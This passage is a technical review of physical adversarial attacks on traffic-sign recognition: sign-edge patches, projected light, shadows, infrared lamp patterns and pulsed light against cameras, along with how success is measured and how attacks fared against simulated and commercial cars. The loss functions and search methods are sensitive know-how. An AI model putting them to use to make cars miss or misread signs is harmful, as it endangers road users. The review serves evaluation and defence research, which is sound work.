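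Even a natural-looking patch can look out of place in the middle of a speed limit sign. Ji, Hu and colleagues point out in *The Outline of Deception* (2025) that most patches cover the number or symbol, where drivers look. They moved the pattern to a narrow ring along the sign's edge. An image-segmentation model traces the sign's outline, and the ring's width is 4% of the image's shorter side, so it covers less than 10% of the pixels on average. A generator network then takes texture from the sign's own rim and adds a correction to it.

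They train the generator to minimise

L = L_adv + λ₁ · L_colour + g(ΔE) · λ₂ · L_texture

L_adv is the logit of the correct class, averaged over random rotations, sizes and lighting. The other two terms penalise differences in colour and texture between the ring and the sign's original edge. ΔE measures the colour difference as people perceive it, and g switches the texture term on gradually:

g(ΔE) = σ( 4 · (12 − ΔE) )

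As the colour difference falls from 14 to 11, g rises from about 0.0003 to 0.98. The generator therefore matches the colours first and then refines the texture, on the reasoning that nobody notices fine texture in a ring of the wrong colour. Ji and colleagues deliberately set the threshold at 12, giving up some concealment to make the attack more successful. On the scale they cite, any difference above 10 is clearly noticeable.

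The ring reached peak success rates of 80% to 92% in digital tests on four sign classifiers. For the physical test, Ji and colleagues printed altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, and cropped the pictures before classifying them. The attack succeeded in 78% of cases on the classifier they had computed it for and in 43% to 52% on the other three. Success fell as the distance grew. All four classifiers read the unaltered prints correctly.

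These distances are short even after allowing for the small prints. A sheet of A4 is 21 cm wide, so at 1.5 m it looks about as large as a 75 cm sign at 5.4 m. On a sign of that size, the ring would be roughly 3 cm wide and would span a single pixel at 30 m for the camera in the earlier example. The classifiers also received cropped signs, so no detector had to find them first. The result is therefore weak evidence about a car on the road, where a narrow ring would be among the first details to disappear.

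### Projected light and shadows

An attacker can use light to change how a sign looks without touching it. In *SLAP*, Martinovic and colleagues (2020) projected a computed pattern onto a stop sign to attack both object detectors and sign classifiers. The attacker can switch the pattern on for one car and then off, leaving nothing on the sign. The pattern can also cover the entire sign, which helped it evade SentiNet, a method for detecting adversarial patches. Training a model on such patterns was a more effective defence, reducing the attack's effect by up to 80%, even in conditions that favoured the attacker.

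Daylight is the main physical obstacle to projector attacks. A projector can only add to the existing light, so its effect on the camera image shrinks as that light gets stronger. A projection that doubles the brightness of a white area at dusk adds only 1% when the ambient light is a hundred times stronger. Projections work best in dim surroundings, where passers-by can also see them.

*Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that casts a shadow on part of a traffic sign, using a common natural phenomenon instead of an artificial light source. The method searches for a suitable shadow without access to the model's weights. The survey *Single-Image Shadow Removal Using Deep Learning* (2024) reports that the shadows misled networks in both digital and physical settings.

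Ji and colleagues compared the shadow attack with their edge patches on a ResNet-18 sign classifier, using digital images. The two had similar success rates, but the shadow changed the average pixel value by three times as much. People may still find the shadow less suspicious, since shadows fall on signs every day. The attack needs direct light from a predictable direction, so an overcast sky would remove the shadow, and the sun's movement would gradually shift it across the sign.

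### Infrared patterns

Camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Many cameras have a filter that blocks it, but without that filter, infrared light on a sign changes the colours in the image. Sato and colleagues (2024) used the reflection of an infrared laser, which appears in the image as a large spot on the sign. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, argue that such a spot can lower a model's confidence in the correct label but gives the attacker too few options to choose which wrong label the model outputs.

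Zimmer and colleagues instead projected a pattern of squares. An infrared lamp lights the sign through a printed transparent film. Where the print blocks the light, the sign keeps its normal colours, and elsewhere they shift, mostly towards red. The simulation computes the new value of each colour channel c as

IR_c = VIS_c + ρ_c · VIS_red

VIS is the image without the lamp. The factor ρ_c is largest for the red channel and shrinks as ambient light gets stronger. According to this formula, white and red areas brighten the most, because both have high red values, while black numerals hardly change.

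The search for a pattern uses only the classifier's scores. It starts with randomly placed squares, moves some of them at random, and keeps the new arrangement if the wrong class's score rises relative to the correct one's. It moves fewer squares at a time as it proceeds. Zimmer and colleagues also averaged over simulated views that varied in perspective, size, brightness and alignment, so that the pattern would work outdoors.

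In digital tests on German signs at a simulated 2,000 lux, the attack made the classifier label higher speed limits as the lowest one in 92% of cases. At 4,000 lux, the rate dropped to 41%. Full daylight often exceeds 10,000 lux, so the attack suits dusk, night or deep shade. Headlights are too weak to wash out the pattern, since regulations limit their light to about 22 lux at sign height 9 m away.

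Simulated hiding attacks on YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN also succeeded almost every time at low light levels. Patterns computed on one of these detectors hid the sign from the other in more than 93% of cases. Patterns transferred less reliably between sign classifiers, with success rates of 56% to 77%.

Zimmer and colleagues ran the road test at about 1,000 lux. They mounted a camera without an infrared filter at the rear-view mirror and drove past the sign, starting 30 m away. The targeted attacks on the classifier succeeded in 94% to 99% of the cropped frames at 10 km/h and in 85% to 98% at 30 km/h. The hiding attack succeeded in 80% and 86%. Although the car was moving, the lamp stood 2 m from the sign and the researchers had aligned it by hand beforehand.

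The attack works only if the filter is missing. Zimmer and colleagues say that many carmakers leave it out because it costs money and worsens vision in low light. They did not test the attack on a production car's own recognition system, so the experiment does not establish how many cars it would affect.

*The Spectrum Strikes Back* describes a rotating infrared display used to attack sign classifiers. A camera blends the light from the fast-moving display into a complete pattern. Unlike a printed film, the display can change its pattern or stay dark until the attacker triggers it.

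### Pulsed light against the camera

Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, shone pulsed light at the camera instead of altering the sign. Many cameras merge several exposures of different lengths to keep detail in both bright and dark areas. This relies on the light staying constant across the exposures. In one commercial sensor, the shortest exposure lasts 0.8 milliseconds and the longest lasts 50, so a brief pulse can easily miss the short exposure but is likely to fall within the long one. The exposures are then inconsistent, and the merged image may come out too dark, too bright or full of glare.

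The effect varied greatly between cameras. Compared with a steady light of the same measured brightness, the pulses made half of one smartphone's frames at least 80% darker, but made images from several other cameras brighter. Merging exposures cannot explain the whole effect, because 27% of frames from a camera that took only single exposures were also at least 50% darker.

Domeke and colleagues then tested an open-source driver-assistance system in a parked car, with the light 3 m in front of its camera. A traffic cone became much darker in 23% of the frames. The area around a speed-limit sign became brighter, and glare and lens flare made the sign harder to see. The system also stopped displaying its planned path, but the researchers could not tell which component was responsible. They did not run a sign classifier or detector on the images, so they did not show that a car would miss or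 misread the sign.

Daylight suppresses this attack too. In simulation, the strongest light darkened the image by 80% at night and brightened it by less than 4% during the day. The effect also dropped sharply beyond about 10 m. Cameras that capture the full range of brightness in a single exposure don't have the time gap between exposures that the attack exploits. A camera that merges exposures could discard the one that differs from the rest. In simulated night scenes, doing so reduced the median brightness error from 60% to 13%.

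### Results of the physical tests

The percentages in the table are shares of frames or photographs. The tests used different cameras, signs and light levels, so a higher percentage does not necessarily mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Target | Distance | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, hiding stickers | Detector | Up to 25 m | 6 and 30 km/h | 60–75% |
| Zhao and colleagues, appearing poster | Detector | Up to 25 m | 6 and 30 km/h | 63–81% |
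| Jia and colleagues, hiding | Detector (YOLOv5) | Up to 30 m | 20–30 km/h | 96% |
| Jia and colleagues, appearing | Detector (YOLOv5) | Up to 30 m | 20–30 km/h | 60% |
| Jia and colleagues, misclassification | Detector (YOLOv5) | Up to 30 m | 20–30 km/h | 90% (any wrong class), 93% (chosen class) |
| Ji and colleagues, edge patch on A4 paper | Classifier | 0.5–1.5 m | Not moving | 78%; 43–52% on other classifiers |
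| Zimmer and colleagues, infrared, chosen class | Classifier | Up to 30 m | 10 and 30 km/h | 85–99% |
| Zimmer and colleagues, infrared, hiding | Detector | Up to 30 m | 10 and 30 km/h | 80–86% |
| Domeke and colleagues, pulsed light | Camera | 3 m from light to camera | Parked | Glare around the sign; recognition not tested |

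## How is a physical attack on a road sign measured?

Success rates from different physical tests are hard to compare because each team chooses its own distances, thresholds and definition of success. However, most teams follow the same two steps, which come from the work on RP2. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) noted that no standard test existed and proposed one in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, a revised version of the first RP2 paper. The tester first photographs the sign from a grid of fixed distances and angles, then films it from a moving car, starting about 250 feet away. Eykholt's team used every tenth video frame, assuming that a car would classify only some frames and act on a majority vote. Using every fifteenth frame made no significant difference.

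In both steps, the tester also records an unaltered sign from the same positions. If N counts views, the success rate is

N(unaltered sign read correctly, and altered sign given the target label) / N(unaltered sign read correctly)

Other teams have adapted the grid. *GRAPHITE* (2020) presents an attack on sign classifiers and tests it with five photographs from each of 14 positions, between 5 and 40 feet from the sign. In drive-by tests, two altered stop signs fooled the classifier in 97.5% and 82.1% of frames, in line with the results from the photographs.

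Researchers who attack detectors often leave the unaltered sign out of the calculation. Zhao and colleagues calculated a frame-level success rate by dividing the number of frames in which the attack fooled the detector by the total number of frames in the video. Eykholt and colleagues did the same in their 2018 test on YOLOv2.

### One drive, four scores

Suppose a car films an altered stop sign in 100 frames while driving from 30 m to 5 m away, and the attacker wants the detector to report a speed limit. The detector reports a stop sign with at least 50% confidence in 25 frames and with 30% to 50% confidence in another 15. It reports a speed limit in 20 frames and nothing in 40. On a second drive, past an unaltered sign, it misses the sign in the 30 most distant frames and finds it in the other 70. The altered sign also goes undetected in the 30 most distant frames of the first drive.

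| What counts as success | Successes | Frames counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stop sign with at least 50% confidence | 75 | 100 | 75% |
| No stop sign with at least 30% confidence | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| No stop sign at 50%, where the detector found the unaltered sign | 45 | 70 | 64% |
| "Speed limit" reported, where the detector found the unaltered sign | 20 | 70 | 29% |

Published tests have used versions of all four rules. A high threshold raises the measured success rate of a hiding attack, as in the 2018 transfer test on Faster R-CNN. For a targeted attack, the score depends heavily on whether other errors count. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues altered a right-turn sign so that a classifier would label it a stop sign. This worked in 11 of 15 photographs, or 73%. The classifier also mislabelled the sign in the other four, so the rate for any error was 100%.

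They had also cropped each picture by hand to match the unaltered photographs. When they used random crops that kept most of the sign in view, the targeted success rate of their rectangular stickers fell from 100% to 70% on one classifier and from 80% to 60% on the other.

The range of distances can distort the score even more, because a detector misses any sign that is far enough away. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested RP2 stickers against YOLOv2 in nine distance bands between 4 and 45 m and reported an average success rate of 71.2%. But YOLOv2 never detected the unaltered sign beyond 20 m either. By the same calculation, the unaltered sign has a "success rate" of 66.4%, so the stickers added only about 5 percentage points. For Jia and colleagues' attack on YOLOv5, the rates are 41.0% with the pattern and 26.0% without it.

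An average also does not show the distances at which an attack fails. In a car with spatial memorisation, one short stretch of successful detection can be enough for the car to remember the sign, so Wang, Xie and colleagues proposed two other scores, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. A simpler remedy is to report each distance separately, as *The Spectrum Strikes Back* does for 5, 10, 15 and 20 m.

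Distances mean little without the size of the print, because a half-size sign at 5 m is as wide in the image as a full-size sign at 10 m. Ji and colleagues, for example, used A4 sheets.

A car's speed affects how many frames the detector has in which to find the sign. At 20 frames per second, a car records about 268 frames over the last 30 m before a sign at 5 mph, but only 38 at 35 mph. A slow test therefore makes a hiding attack harder by giving the detector more chances to find the sign, but it also helps the attack by reducing motion blur, which could wash out the pattern.

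The number of drives matters more than the number of frames, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Wang, Xie and colleagues drove past each sign, altered or unaltered, three times and kept the light between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. They say earlier researchers made only one attempt per test. Three drives is still a small sample, because a pattern that works on only 37% of drives would succeed on all three in about one test in 20.

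### Patches on photographs of real signs

Printing and filming signs takes so long that most teams test only a few. Digital tests can cover thousands of images but often use a flat, evenly lit drawing of a sign. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) instead places digital patches on photographs of 14,651 real road signs from a worldwide collection of street images.

The program first matches the geometry. For each sign, it locates four reference points, such as corners, and uses them to work out how a flat patch on the sign would look from the camera's position. (Triangular signs have only three usable points, so the match is less exact.) It then matches the lighting by changing each pixel value P of the patch to

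P′ = αP + β

Here β is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values, which represents its dark areas, and α is the difference between the 80th percentile, which represents its light areas, and β. Suppose the 80th percentile is 0.6 and the 20th is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Then α is 0.4 and β is 0.2, so a white pixel in the patch becomes 0.6 and a black one becomes 0.2. The pattern keeps 40% of its contrast, as it might on a shaded sign.

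To check how closely a digital patch matches a printed one, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 real signs in four scenes with different lighting, each with and without a printed patch. Matching the full perspective placed the digital patch's corners about a third more accurately than just moving and resizing it. The digital patch's pixel values still differed from the printed patch's by a root mean square of about 0.11.

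They then attacked three detectors with full access to each: Faster R-CNN, the single-stage model YOLOF and the transformer-based DINO. They computed one patch for each type of sign, not for each photograph. An attack counted as successful if the detector found the unaltered sign but missed or mislabelled the one with the patch. For comparison, they ran the same attacks on drawings of signs pasted at random positions into street scenes. The table shows the success rates in per cent for a version of the benchmark that groups the signs into 11 types by shape and size.

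| Patch size (inches) | Faster R-CNN, drawings | Faster R-CNN, photographs | YOLOF, drawings | YOLOF, photographs | DINO, drawings | DINO, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 10 × 10 | 73.1 | 39.2 | 88.6 | 38.9 | 56.9 | 28.0 |
| One, 10 × 20 | 88.3 | 56.1 | 91.1 | 52.8 | 72.6 | 38.4 |
| Two, 10 × 20 each | 99.6 | 82.0 | 100.0 | 86.1 | 96.4 | 83.5 |

Every attack looked stronger on drawings than on photographs. For octagonal signs, the smallest patch fooled Faster R-CNN in 97.5% of drawings but 27.7% of photographs. The sign types also ranked differently, so no fixed correction can turn a result on drawings into a realistic one.

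Lighting explains more of the gap than geometry does. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting step, the attack success rate rose by 14 percentage points on Faster R-CNN and 23 on YOLOF. Without that step, the patch keeps its full contrast and stands out from a dull sign more than a printed patch would. Simplifying the geometry had a much smaller effect.

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches on road signs may be less of a threat than researchers had believed. The results support this for small patches, but two large patches, which cover about as much of a sign as the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues or Zhao and colleagues, succeeded on more than 80% of the signs in the table. The benchmark therefore doesn't contradict those earlier tests. It also leaves out printing errors. Because each photograph shows a sign from only one position, the benchmark can't be used to test whether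 a sign would stay hidden throughout a car's approach.

In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested 23 attacks on 48 detectors. They used simulated scenes instead of real photographs so that they could set the physical conditions exactly.

### Tests with a small car

In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) used a small research vehicle with its own camera and onboard computer. They did this because detectors are often trained on tidy, centred pictures of signs and may behave differently on images from a car's camera.

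They therefore built the training images from background pictures taken with the vehicle's own camera. They corrected the lens distortion and pasted in German signs from GTSRB at random positions and sizes, on backgrounds of similar brightness. They then put the distortion back so that the pasted signs bent at the edges as real ones would. They trained two YOLOv5 models on these images, a larger one for computing the patches and a smaller one to run on the vehicle.

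D'Urso and colleagues used a generative network to produce patches, starting from images of a peacock, a dog and a bear. They printed each patch in three sizes, stuck it at three places on a stop sign and placed the sign at five distances between 0.30 and 0.90 m. The vehicle and the sign stood still while the detector ran for 15 seconds. They repeated the test with plain white and black squares to measure how much of the effect came from covering part of the sign. The table shows the detector's average confidence in "stop sign" and how much the largest patches changed it.

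| Distance | Unaltered sign | White square | Black square | Peacock | Dog | Bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.36 | −0.32 | −0.36 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.24 | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.31 | −0.30 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.15 | −0.14 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.11 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

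Most of the effect came from covering the sign. At the closest distance, the computed patterns lowered the confidence by only about 0.1 more than the plain squares did, and at 0.60 m the black square worked better than any of the computed patterns. Without the plain squares as controls, the drop of 0.36 would seem to come from the pattern alone. That drop leaves an average confidence of 0.42, so whether the sign goes undetected depends on the threshold.

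The closest distance is also unrealistic. The largest patch filled about 14% of the camera image at 0.30 m, which by geometry means about 1.6% at 0.90 m. For the example camera from earlier, with an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels, an entire stop sign 5 m away fills about 2%. The patches had almost no effect at 0.90 m, where their size in the image was closest to what a real car's camera would capture.

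A small vehicle lets researchers run many controlled tests cheaply, with a real print, a real lens and a detector small enough for an onboard computer. It can't reproduce full-size distances or road speeds. Nothing moved in this test, so it included no motion blur or braking. The team also trained its own detector, so the results are weak evidence about commercial systems.

### From missed frames to a missed stop

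A car may miss a stop sign in many frames and still stop in time. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested this in a closed-loop simulation, in which the car's reactions determine what it sees next. They filmed printed signs from a traffic lane and measured how often each detector found them in each distance band. In the simulator, they then deleted detections at random to match those rates. For example, if a detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames at some distance, the simulated car lost 60% of its detections there.

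The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner and a controller that steered and braked. A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line. Each test had ten runs from different starting positions, at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

The RP2 stickers, the stickers by Zhao and colleagues, and the attack by Jia and colleagues were tested in five combinations of attack and detector. The frame-level success rates ranged from 5% to 71%, but the car never ran the stop sign.

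The tracker and the braking distance explain this result. A tracker typically starts to follow an object after four detections in a row and drops it only after six misses in a row. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a, or about 15 m at 30 mph with hard braking of 6 m/s². The attack therefore has to keep the sign out of the tracker until the car is less than 15 m away. But with the stickers by Zhao and colleagues, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m. If the misses are independent, the chance of six in a row is 0.096⁶, or less than one in a million.

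Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the whole system and called the method SysAdv. In the simulated views used to compute the pattern, they drew the sign sizes in the 1/s² proportions of a real approach instead of uniformly. They also left out views from within the braking distance, where a detection comes too late for the car to stop, and views from so far away that the detector rarely finds even an unaltered sign. The table shows the share of runs in which the car did not stop at the sign.

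| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | Realistic sizes only | Critical distances only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% (with an added smoothness term) |
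| Jia and colleagues, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

Ranking these attacks by their frame-level averages would have put them in the wrong order. The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 fooled the detector in 62.3% of frames and made the car run the sign every time at 35 mph. The original RP2 stickers fooled it in 71.2% of frames but never made the car run the sign. Most of their successes came when the car was still too far away for them to affect whether it stopped.

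A slower car was harder to fool. At 25 mph, it needs only about 10 m to stop, so the attack also has to work between 10 and 15 m from the sign. At that range, the redesigned pattern for YOLOv5 succeeded in 4% of frames before the smoothness term was added.

The finding that existing attacks never work depends on the simulated car's settings. When Wang, Luo and colleagues made the car brake more gently, at 3.4 m/s², the original attack on YOLOv5 caused it to run the sign in up to half of the runs at 35 mph. At that speed and braking rate, the car needs about 36 m to stop, and YOLOv5 often misses even unaltered signs at that distance. The paper gives no violation rate for an unaltered sign under these settings, so distance alone may have caused some of the violations. With hard braking, the original attack never succeeded.

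Deleting detections independently is another simplification. Real misses tend to come in runs because neighbouring frames look alike, and trackers drop a sign after a run of misses. Detections cluster too, which helps the tracker find the sign, so clustering could help or hurt the tracker overall. The redesigned attacks also required full access to the detector. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the 2023 result as a reason to run closed-loop tests on real hardware.

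Simulations with other cars have produced different results. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a simulated car that brakes once it detects a stop sign with enough confidence. The car drove past an altered sign without stopping, but it was travelling at 85 km/h, and stopping from that speed takes about 46 m even with hard braking.

Attacks that create a false sign need a different measure of success. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians wear patterned T-shirts meant to look like stop signs to a detector, and the test checks whether the simulated car comes to a complete stop. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports that its patterns caused unnecessary emergency stops in 100% of simulated tests, while the older attacks used for comparison caused none.

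### What a credible test reports

- Results for an unaltered sign at the same distances and, for stickers, results for plain ones of the same size.
- Success rates for each distance band, including the distances at which the car must begin to brake.
- The confidence threshold, with separate counts of missed signs, target labels and other wrong labels.
- The size of the sign and the pattern, and the camera's position relative to the sign.
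- The speed, the light level and the number of separate drives.
- Whether the attacker had access to the detector under test.
- For claims about driving, the tracking and braking settings and the share of runs in which the car did the wrong thing.

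## Do these attacks work on the sign recognition in commercial cars?

Testers of a production car can usually see only what the dashboard displays, not missed frames or confidence scores. Each drive past a sign therefore shows only whether the car displayed the right sign, a wrong one or nothing. Few teams have run such tests. In the largest, on four recent car models, 28 of 30 hiding attacks failed. Newer appearing attacks have done much better.

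### Early tests on single systems

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues altered speed limit signs so that a car would read a different limit. They computed the changes on their own classifiers, using Carlini and Wagner's loss averaged over random views, and allowed only shades of grey so that the changes would look like wear.

They expected few patterns to transfer to an unknown system, so they tested the patterns before printing any. They showed about 1,500 altered signs on a television screen, photographed the screen from many positions and ran a different classifier on the photographs. About 100 signs fooled that classifier in more than 90% of the positions from which it could read the unaltered version. The team picked some of these by hand, printed them at full size and drove a production car past them at 30 to 70 km/h.

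About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, most of them on almost every lap. The printed signs had already passed the screening, so the 40% is not a share of all the signs the method produced. The figure also depends on how success is defined. Morgulis and colleagues counted it as a success when the car's sign recognition froze for about a minute, which sometimes happened. They counted it as a failure when the car displayed nothing, although that is the aim of a hiding attack.

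In the best-known demonstration, researchers at the security company McAfee made two 2016 Teslas read a 35 mph speed limit sign as 85 mph. They began with several stickers whose patterns they had computed using their own classifier, then removed them one by one until a single small piece of tape was enough. The tape was not a computed pattern, so the result may be better evidence that the camera had trouble telling digits apart than that adversarial examples work on it.

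The cruise control accelerated in response to the false limit (Fortune, 2020). It did so only after the driver switched on a particular function, and the driver braked well before the car reached 85 mph. A 2020 car with a newer version of the camera did not appear to make the same error, though McAfee tested it only briefly.

Another early attack used a projected traffic sign instead of an altered one. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) reports that a commercial driver-assistance unit gave false notifications after a drone projected the sign. Jia and colleagues' test on an unnamed car followed in 2022. Each of these experiments involved only one make of recognition system, so none could show how common the weakness was.

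### Four cars and thirty combinations

Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks work on commercial cars in general. They used four car models from 2023 and 2024, which they keep anonymous under an agreement with the manufacturers. One car reads only stop signs, two read only speed limits and one reads both. The test signs were a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit, which gave five combinations of car and sign.

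They chose the three hiding attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests: the detector version of RP2, the stickers by Zhao and colleagues, and the attack by Jia and colleagues. They computed each attack on two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. With five pairs of car and sign, this gives 30 combinations.

None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the teams' advice. On the detectors used in the original papers, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time for RP2 (originally 63.5%), 84.5% for Zhao and colleagues' attack (originally 60.5%) and 98.7% for Jia and colleagues' attack (originally 98.8%). The later failures are therefore unlikely to be due to poor reproduction.

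The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure. Each car started about 50 m from the sign, too far away to detect an unaltered one, and drove past at 5 mph. The signs were put up only for the test, so no car could have gotten them from map data. A hiding attack succeeded if the car did not display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit as it passed. The cars that recognize speed limits display a new limit only once they are halfway past the sign, because that is where the limit begins to apply.

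All the cars displayed the unaltered signs on every run. The table compares the attacks' success on the cars with the transfer rates in the original papers.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Successful combinations on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successful attacks were on stop signs, against the same car, and both worked on all three runs. One used Faster R-CNN as the surrogate and the other used YOLOv5. Each attack failed on that car when the team swapped the surrogates, and every attack on the car's speed limit recognition also failed. The attack with the highest published transfer rate never worked, although its inventors had reported success on a car they tested.

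The overall success rate was 6.7%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Success was measured per frame in the papers and per drive in this test, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Three failures don't prove that a pattern never works, but 84 failures across 28 combinations make it very unlikely that many of these patterns usually work on these cars.

More runs would have been hard to arrange. Three runs for each of the 14 signs took over two hours per car, including the time to put the signs up and take them down, and the light would have changed during a longer session.

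Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This share is probably too high, because it includes the sales of five brands, one of which they didn't test and listed only to protect the manufacturers' anonymity. Without that brand, the same calculation gives between 19% and 30%, depending on which of the five it is. The researchers also assume that all of a brand's models read signs in the same way.

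### How the cars remember signs

While looking for the cause of the failures, the team discovered spatial memorisation. They parked each car, showed it a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past where the sign had been.

Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. A stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed the spot, and a speed limit appeared when the car reached it. This happened on every run, even after a minute, whereas a tracker typically keeps a lost object for at most three seconds. The fourth car, which recognizes only stop signs, had discarded the sign after 20 seconds on every run.

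Such a memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attack never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second, so its frame-level success rate is 50%. A hiding attack with this profile always fails because the car has already detected and stored the real sign, while an appearing attack always succeeds because the car stores the false one.

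### From frame rates to a whole drive

Wang and colleagues used this reasoning to define two scores, SysHA and SysAA, which estimate how often hiding and appearing attacks succeed over a whole drive. Both scores use frame-level rates that researchers can measure without a commercial car.

Suppose the detector can find an unaltered sign from a distance d, the car drives at speed v, and it must see a sign for a time t to remember it. The car covers a distance vt in that time, so the approach contains

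m = d / (vt)

stretches in which the car could memorise the sign. A hiding attack has to succeed in all of them. If the stretches are independent, its chance of doing so is the product of its success rates in each one.

Researchers rarely measure success in steps of exactly vt. They usually divide the approach into n equal distance bands and measure the frame-level rate fᵢ in each. A band contains m/n stretches, so its rate enters the product m/n times:

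SysHA = Π fᵢ^(m/n)

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every stretch. Its chance of failing in one stretch is 1 − fᵢ, so

SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n)

Wang and colleagues tested the RP2 stickers on YOLOv2 with full access to the detector. The stickers hid the sign in 41.8% of frames at 0–5 m, 10.0% at 5–10 m, 23.8% at 10–15 m, 65.4% at 15–20 m, 99.9% at 20–25 m and 100% at 25–30 m. The average of the six rates is 56.8%, and their product is about 0.0065.

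At 30 mph, a car covers 13.4 m per second. If it needs one second to memorise a sign, a 30 m approach contains m = 2.24 one-second stretches, so m/n is 0.373 and SysHA is 0.0065^0.373, or about 15%. If half a second is enough, m doubles and SysHA falls to about 2%.

The two farthest bands raise the average but hardly affect SysHA, because multiplying by a number close to 1 changes little. This is an advantage of SysHA, because success at that distance may have nothing to do with the stickers. In the 2023 tests by Wang, Luo and colleagues, YOLOv2 never detected even an unaltered sign beyond 20 m. Without those two bands, the frame-level average drops to 35%, while SysHA stays the same.

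The table gives the results for all three attacks when the attacker has full access to the detector. SysHA is an average over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and memorisation times from 0.05 to 1 second.

| Attack | Average frame-level rate | Rate in the weakest band | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% (5–10 m) | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 56.6% (5–10 m) | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 3.1% (15–20 m) | 5.2% |

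Using SysAA can also change how effective a new design appears. Adding Zhao and colleagues' nested pattern to an RP2 appearing attack raised the average frame-level rate by 22 percentage points, but SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100% because the simpler pattern already fooled the detector at some point on almost every approach.

### Weak points in the formula

The formula treats the share of missed frames in a stretch as the chance that the car fails to memorise the sign there. Whether this is right depends on how the memory works. Suppose a camera records 20 frames in a stretch and the attack has an independent 50% chance of hiding the sign in each. If the car needs only one detection to remember the sign, the attack's chance of success is about one in a million. If the car needs 20 detections in a row, the attack almost always succeeds. The formula gives 50% in both cases. The experiment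 with the parked cars can't show whether the formula is right, because the sign was in plain view for at least a second each time.

The stretches are also unlikely to be independent, since the same print, camera and light affect all of them. For two stretches with a success rate of 50% each, the formula gives a hiding attack a 25% chance and an appearing attack a 75% chance. If an attack always succeeds in both stretches or in neither, both chances are 50%. Dependence of this kind makes SysHA too low and SysAA too high, which exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of attack.

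Wang and colleagues state as a theorem that SysAA is never lower than SysHA when the frame-level rates are equal. Their proof works only if m equals n, but the result holds whenever m is at least 1. Let F be the geometric mean of the rates fᵢ and G the geometric mean of the values 1 − fᵢ. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average, and the two ordinary averages add to 1, so F + G is at most 1. Raising F and G to a power of at least 1 can't increase them, so Fᵐ + Gᵐ is also at most 1. Since SysHA equals Fᵐ and SysAA equals 1 − Gᵐ, SysAA is at least as high as SysHA.

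The theorem can fail when m is below 1. For example, m is 0.75 at 30 mph if a detector finds signs only within 10 m and the car needs a second to memorise them. If the rate is 50% throughout, SysHA is then 60% and SysAA is 40%. This is a marginal case, because m is at least 1.9 for the 30 m approaches and the speeds that Wang and colleagues considered.

The gap also varies widely with the rate. With five stretches and the same rate in each, it is largest at 50%, where SysHA is 3.1% and SysAA is 96.9%, a difference of 93.8 points. It shrinks towards zero as the rate approaches 0% or 100%.

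### Does memory explain why the attacks failed?

The results for the individual cars don't follow the pattern that memorisation alone would produce.

| Car | Sign | Successful attacks | Remembers the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
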